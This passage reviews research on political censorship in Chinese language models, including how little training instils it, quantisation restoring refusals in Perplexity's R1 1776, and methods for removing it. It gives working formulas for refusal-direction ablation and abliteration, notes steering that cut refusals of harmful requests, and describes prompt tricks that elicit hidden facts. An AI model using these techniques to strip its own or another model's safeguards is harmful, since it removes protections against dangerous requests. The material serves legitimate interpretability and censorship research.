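The Qwen models are an even clearer case. Their refusals in Chinese went from one to four to none, while their state-aligned score rose throughout and reached the maximum in the models that refused nothing. Refusals alone would suggest that Alibaba increased censorship in 2025 and then removed it. The shift from refusals to state-aligned answers fits the Chinese standard's limit on refusals, though there's no direct evidence that Alibaba made it because of the standard.

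The trend rests on only sixteen questions, so a single refusal moves the rate by six percentage points. In Frank's separate screening of 46 models, the first eight questions suggested that a version of DeepSeek V3 was 75 points more likely to censor a question about China than its Western counterpart, but with 32 questions the difference was minus three. The Qwen models also differ in size, from four to nine billion parameters, and all are far smaller than Alibaba's best models. The rise in the score is modest too, since the 2024 model was already at 4.33. The safest reading is that the newest small Qwen models rarely refuse but still give heavily slanted answers.

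Gemini produced all of these scores and may have inflated some of them. When Frank compared judges on 96 other answers, Gemini classed 45% as politically evasive, Claude Haiku 32% and a human rater 16%. Gemini often mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones, and no human checked the perfect 5.00s. But it didn't give high scores to everything, since GLM-4 and all the models' answers about Western events scored close to 1. Human raters also found the Party's framing in 94% of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers, so that model's high score isn't just an artefact of the judge.

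CAISI measures agreement with Party talking points, which catches slanted answers but can miss refusals and evasions. A proper test has to report refusals and the content of answers separately, in each language.

### A distilled model that looks uncensored in English

A model distilled from R1 can also look almost uncensored or thoroughly state-aligned, depending on the prompt's language and on what the tester counts. In *R1dacted*, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen version censored only 0.29% of the English prompts, and it refused none of Frank's English questions. Human raters found the Party's framing in 78% of its answers in Chinese and factual errors in 34%, and they judged none of the answers accurate.

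The distilled model's slant may have come from Qwen rather than from R1. In Frank's tests, Qwen2.5 7B, a close relative of the model that DeepSeek started from, was even more slanted in Chinese. Alibaba's training may have put the slant there, or Qwen may have absorbed it from censored Chinese text. R1's outputs may have added to it, because the Llama model distilled from R1 refuses questions on Chinese political subjects that the original Llama answers. Giving the same Chinese questions to the distilled Qwen and Llama models and to the models that DeepSeek started from would separate these influences. Of the two distilled models, Frank tested only the Qwen version.

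### Deflection in larger models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that much larger Chinese models also withhold help without refusing. They tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, along with four American models and two small open-weight ones. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or researching a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

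In English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Asking for help organising other people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for taking an anti-government position. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the refusal gap between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 20. But deflections rose from 2.2% of political answers in English to 23% in Chinese. The models pointed the user to official channels, for example, or hedged too heavily to be useful. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though it remained smaller than in English. Counting only refusals would make the models seem considerably more helpful in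 Chinese than they were.

These results are weak evidence about the weights, because Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the models from the services that ran them and counted blocks by a platform's filter as refusals. They also turned reasoning off and asked for help with politics rather than for facts. Two AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the researchers describe that coding as preliminary.

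The American models refused 23% of the English requests set in China and almost none of the others. Some reluctance to help with Chinese politics therefore occurs even in models built outside China, and anyone who tested only Chinese models would attribute all of it to the Chinese government.

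## Removing the censorship, and what remains afterwards

Very little training can make a model censor. In the Taiwan experiment, Naseh and colleagues made a Qwen model censor nearly every new question about Taiwan with 30 scripted answers, less than 3% of its training data.

Refusals were even easier to teach. When the researchers paired ten Taiwan questions with the same stock apology, the model censored 98.5% of the test prompts, compared with 82% after ten scripted answers. They suggest this is because a fixed sentence is easier to memorise.

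If a few dozen examples can add this behaviour, it probably leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove the censorship. But removing it takes more than ending the refusals, because the model may then give the official account or make something up.

### Perplexity's retrained R1

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and released the result as R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages, along with factual answers. In a test described in Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers across more than 1,000 examples. Perplexity calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual",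 but this test can't establish accuracy because it only looked for evasion and sanitising.

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them. For 600 of those prompts, they then compared R1 1776's answers with the ones the original R1 gave when forced to reason first. Two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, chose the more factually accurate answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 over R1 1776 by 58% to 42%, and o3 did so by 62.5% to 37.5%.

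These figures show which of two answers judges preferred, not how often either was accurate, so the 58% doesn't mean the original R1 was right 58% of the time. A judge may think both answers are excellent or both are poor, and a single wrong date can decide the choice.

In one published example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims, since Qin became an activist in the late 1970s and signed the manifesto but didn't write it. Naseh and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's training may have made the model less factual. That's plausible, but they relied on AI judges and didn't compare the two models' accuracy on unrelated subjects.

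### Censorship that returned after compression

A fixed set of test prompts can miss subjects that its creators didn't think of. Rager and colleagues built a crawler that looks for forbidden topics without a prepared list. It starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening of the model's reasoning, such as the first words of a numbered list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list. The crawler takes the first ten entries, discards any that closely match topics it already has, and checks whether the model refuses requests about the rest. It then randomly picks one of the topics it has collected and repeats the process from there.

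The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety-training data is public. The crawler found 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, only slightly more than the 77% they found by asking the model directly. It was much more useful on the Llama model distilled from R1, where it found many forbidden Chinese political topics even though asking directly had revealed none.

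Rager and colleagues then tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, it answered questions on the Chinese political topics. Companies often compress a model to save memory by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed version of R1 1776 refused to answer questions on ten groups of these topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen, it produced an empty reasoning trace and an apology, as R1 does. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

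Compression only rounds a model's weights, so it can't add knowledge of which subjects Beijing forbids. The refusals must therefore have survived Perplexity's retraining in some form, and a small change to the weights was enough to bring them back. This is strong evidence that retraining can suppress censorship without erasing it, though it covers only the 70-billion-parameter model. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's API and saw no censorship, so they may have tested after the fix or reached a different version.

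### Refusal directions and abliteration

Retraining a model as large as R1 is expensive. It is cheaper to change its activations, as Cyberey and Evans did to make a model reason about Tiananmen. The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which found that removing one direction from a model's activations could stop it from refusing.

To find this direction, researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, one that it refuses and one that it answers. They record the activations at a chosen layer, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its own length gives the refusal direction, v:

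v = (average for refused prompts − average for answered prompts) / length of that difference

They can then remove the part of any activation h that lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in h and v. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 6) for refused prompts and (2, 2) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). For the refused average, h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, and subtracting 7.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24). For the answered average, h·v = 2.8, and subtracting 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves the same result. The two averages are then identical, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them to determine whether the model refuses. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and individual prompts still differ in other ways.

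Abliteration makes this change permanent by editing the weights, so the activations don't have to be corrected each time the model runs. An engineer replaces every weight matrix W that writes to the activations with W − v(vᵀW). The edited model can no longer write anything along v, and anyone can download and run it like any other model.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used a related method that does not change the weights. They subtract a small multiple of the direction from the activations at several layers while the model runs. They tested it on three Qwen models, using 340 political prompts and 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse.

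| Model | Political: refused before | Political: refused after | Harmful: refused before | Harmful: refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 4B, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen 4B, no reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

Newer Qwen models tend to give state-aligned answers instead of refusing, but the AI judge in this study also counted propaganda and changes of subject as refusals. The fall in the 80-billion-parameter model's refusal rate is therefore more than a switch from refusing to giving propaganda. However, García-Ferrero and colleagues considered 30% to 40% a reasonable refusal rate for the political prompts, since some of the prompts incite insurrection. At 24%, the steered model may be answering requests it should refuse, and the separate test of harmful requests wouldn't reveal this.

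The simple difference of averages didn't work as well. Computed from prompts about China, it cut political refusals in the large model to 33%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 81%. The researchers' best method added mathematics, code and everyday conversation to the prompts that the model answers, and gave less weight to any direction in which the answered prompts varied a lot. This kept the model safe, but its score on a set of engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%.

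García-Ferrero and colleagues think the small models lost their safety because they represent all refusals similarly, while the large model represents political and harmful requests separately. The experiment can't confirm this because it included only one large model and used different steering settings for each model. Frank found that the political and safety directions in Qwen3-8B are almost perpendicular, so a fairly small model can separate them, at least by that measure.

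The study also didn't test whether the new answers were true, so a model that stopped refusing but gave a made-up account of Tiananmen would count as a success.

### Whether the facts are still there

Casademunt and colleagues did measure truthfulness, using 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Liu Xiaobo. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times and checked them with another model, which left more than 1,500 facts. They then asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

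The researchers compared several ways of getting the models to tell the truth:

| Method | 32B: facts recovered | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: facts recovered | 8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 37% | 26% | 45% |
| Abliteration | 86% | 23% | 42% | 58% |
| Honesty training | 77% | 33% | 73% | 37% |
| 16 truthful answers placed before the question | 86% | 21% | 50% | 48% |
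| Plain text completion | 85% | 17% | 61% | 29% |

The honesty training taught the models to answer honestly after an instruction to deceive, or to admit to a deception earlier in the conversation. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, but the share of facts that the eight-billion-parameter model recovered rose from 26% to 73%. It can't have learned these facts from the new training, so it must already have had them.

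It's less clear whether the focus on honesty caused the improvement. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, though by less. Filling the prompt with random earlier conversations helped too, even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of these methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information. If so, the censorship is fragile enough for unrelated training to weaken it. But training on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made the model less honest.

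Abliteration recovered more facts in both models, but only in the 32-billion-parameter model did it reduce the number of answers containing a falsehood. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 17.6% of answers to 0.6%, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%, because the model often said something false instead of refusing. The test may understate how well abliteration works, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that tended to produce falsehoods. They expected abliteration to do much better on questions that a model always refuses.

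No method eliminated the falsehoods. The best result, 17% for the larger model, was still well above GPT-4.1 mini's 4%, though GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage because it had supplied the facts.

The models were good at recognising their own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's. The researchers asked each model whether these answers were accurate, leaving out any that were hard to classify as true or false. The larger model flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones, while the smaller model flagged 96% and 29% respectively. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model to confess to its own falsehoods, it did worse than chance. It could evidently use its knowledge more reliably to judge an answer than to write a truthful one or admit that its own was false.

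Two of the methods also worked on R1-0528, DeepSeek's heavily censored update. Placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before each prompt raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 92% and lowered the share of answers containing a falsehood from 38% to 13%. The other method was plain text completion. The researchers wrote a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI dodges the question, followed by the label "Unbiased AI:", and had the model continue the text. This lowered the share of answers containing a falsehood to 6%. Neither method changes the weights, so even this version of R1 has most of the facts that its ordinary answers leave out.

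### Removing a "political" direction

Frank tried to remove a different direction. He found it by comparing 24 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China with 24 similar prompts on other subjects, rather than comparing refused prompts with answered ones. This "political" direction reflects what a prompt is about as well as how the model responds to it.

Removing this direction from Qwen3-8B ended the refusals, but only 1% of the 96 answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 19% were incoherent. The model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and it replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party, with Waterloo. Frank reports that 72% of answers had a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to only 59% in his table. The total comes close to 72% only if it includes vague answers that lost the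 topic altogether.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's knowledge of these events is entangled with its censorship of them, but his method pushes the activations so hard that it could damage the answers even if the two were separate. His formula multiplies the part to be subtracted by a strength, which he varied from 2 to 20. A strength of 1 would remove the direction exactly, and anything higher pushes the activation past zero. At a strength of 8, where refusals disappeared, the 7.8 in the earlier example would become −54.6.

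Removing the direction for harmful requests from the same model produced no wrong events, which is some evidence against that explanation, because it shows that a strong push doesn't always have this effect. But the removal also produced no fully accurate answers, and 35% of responses were still refusals.

The abstract reports a much better outcome for the other three models (Zhipu's GLM-4, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and the small Qwen model distilled from R1), where removing the direction "eliminates censorship and produces accurate factual output". Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the change (46.9%) and 17 of 32 after it (53.1%). Evasive answers fell from six to four. These models had refused none of Frank's English questions before the change, so there was little censorship to remove. The experiment suggests that the change did them little harm, but it is weak evidence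 that the method uncensors a model.

The direction also depends heavily on the prompts used to find it. In Qwen3-8B, a direction found using only Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. A direction found using prompts on eight subjects lowered refusals across a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. If a single direction controlled all of the model's political censorship, the one drawn from eight subjects should have reduced refusals much more.

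A later study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), examined how models turn a sensitive subject into a refusal. It identified one small component of Qwen3-8B that appears to help trigger this process. Disabling that component weakened the refusal signal in five of the six later components tested. In Phi-4-mini, disabling one such component left 32 of 33 refusals of harmful requests in place, while intervening on ten components across several layers left eight.
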